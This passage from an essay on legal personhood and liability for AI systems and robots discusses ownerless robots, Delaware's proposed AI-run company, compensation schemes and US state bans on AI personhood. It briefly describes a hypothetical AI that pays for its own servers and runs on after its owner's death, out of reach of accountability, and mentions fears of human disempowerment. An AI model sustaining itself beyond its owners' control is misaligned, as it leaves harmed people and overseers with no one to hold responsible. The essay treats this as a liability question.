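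*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) draws the same distinction but rejects both kinds of personhood for AI. Hoel and Aguirre fear that almost any rights for AI, including corporate ones, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They want AI systems to be controlled by natural persons, and they want a register so that the systems cannot shield anyone from liability. Their fear applies much more to an AI that can own property and run a business than to a delivery robot with an account that only a court can spend from.

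### Robots with no reachable owner

Some recent papers revive the idea of legal personhood for machines that have no owner to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it harms someone, there is no owner to sue. The paper compares it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victim, and might similarly seize an AI system's capital or halt its software. The paper proposes giving each kind of system only the rights and duties that solve a practical problem, without deciding whether it is conscious.

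A physical robot is less likely to outlast its owner, because somebody has to charge and repair it. A more realistic case is a cheap delivery robot whose foreign manufacturer has gone out of business and whose local owner removed the serial number and never came forward after an accident.

Alexander and colleagues do not think a lawsuit against a ship makes the ship responsible. Such suits let a court decide what happens to an object when the court cannot reach its owner. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and a consignment of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and nobody concluded that the goods were at fault. A legislature could let courts seize abandoned robots in the same way without making them legal persons, which considerably weakens the case for personhood. Selling a ship can also raise enough to pay large claims, whereas the sale of the delivery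 robot raised only €10,000.

The rest of the money has to come from someone who paid before the accident. If the authorities can make an owner register a robot and fill its fund, they can also make the owner insure it. An owner who avoids the register will probably not have filled a fund either. Uninsured and hit-and-run drivers have caused this problem for decades. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers pay for, compensates many of their victims. The EU's new product liability directive also makes importers liable when a manufacturer is outside the EU, and lets member states use compensation schemes when every liable company is insolvent or has disappeared.

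*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that an AI system act through an operating company with its own assets, inside a holding company that humans control and that is ultimately liable. This would protect a victim better than a small fund, provided the holding company had money. Brensing is developing a pilot with EU limited companies, which suggests that much of the plan needs no new kind of legal person.

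Delaware is considering a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in which an AI agent would run the business. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, made the case for it in a Fortune commentary (2026), arguing that a legal identity would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the plan because it sells AI for legal compliance. According to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, an agent's contracts would bind an AIC only if the company's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority.

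Each AIC would have a single human or corporate member, with conditional protection from the AIC's debts. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* adds that AICs would have to meet capital requirements and disclose their status to the parties they dealt with. Regulators could suspend them, and the trial would end after 30 months unless lawmakers extended it.

An AIC could hold property, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, so it could presumably own a delivery robot. The injured cyclist would then sue the AIC as the robot's owner. Telling the AIC's business partners about its status would not protect her, just as a trader's knowledge of the peculium did not protect a stranger in the street. Her compensation would depend on how much capital the AIC had to hold and when its member had to pay.

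The AIC was still a proposal on 19 November 2026, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described how it would work. In October, US House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer had asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

### States that forbid AI personhood

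Other US states have instead denied AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, excludes "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator is preparing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

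| State | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law passed in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law passed in 2023 |
| Utah | Law passed in 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law passed in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026; no recorded action after 21 April |
| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Legislator announced a bill in September 2026 |

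Several of these measures combine liability rules with claims about consciousness. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and also prevent them from owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost accepts that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software, but objects that the laws permanently settle an open scientific question. He would prefer them to expire unless legislators renew them. A legislature worried only about liability could leave out consciousness and provide that a robot's legal status never reduces its owner's or manufacturer's liability.

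A ban on personhood stops an owner from leaving a victim with only an underfunded robot to sue, but it does not specify who should pay instead. Ohio's bill does make users of AI liable, but under Tennessee's law the cyclist would still have to find grounds for suing the shop or the manufacturer, such as carelessness or a defect. The shop could also put each robot into its own limited company, as Carlton did with his taxis.
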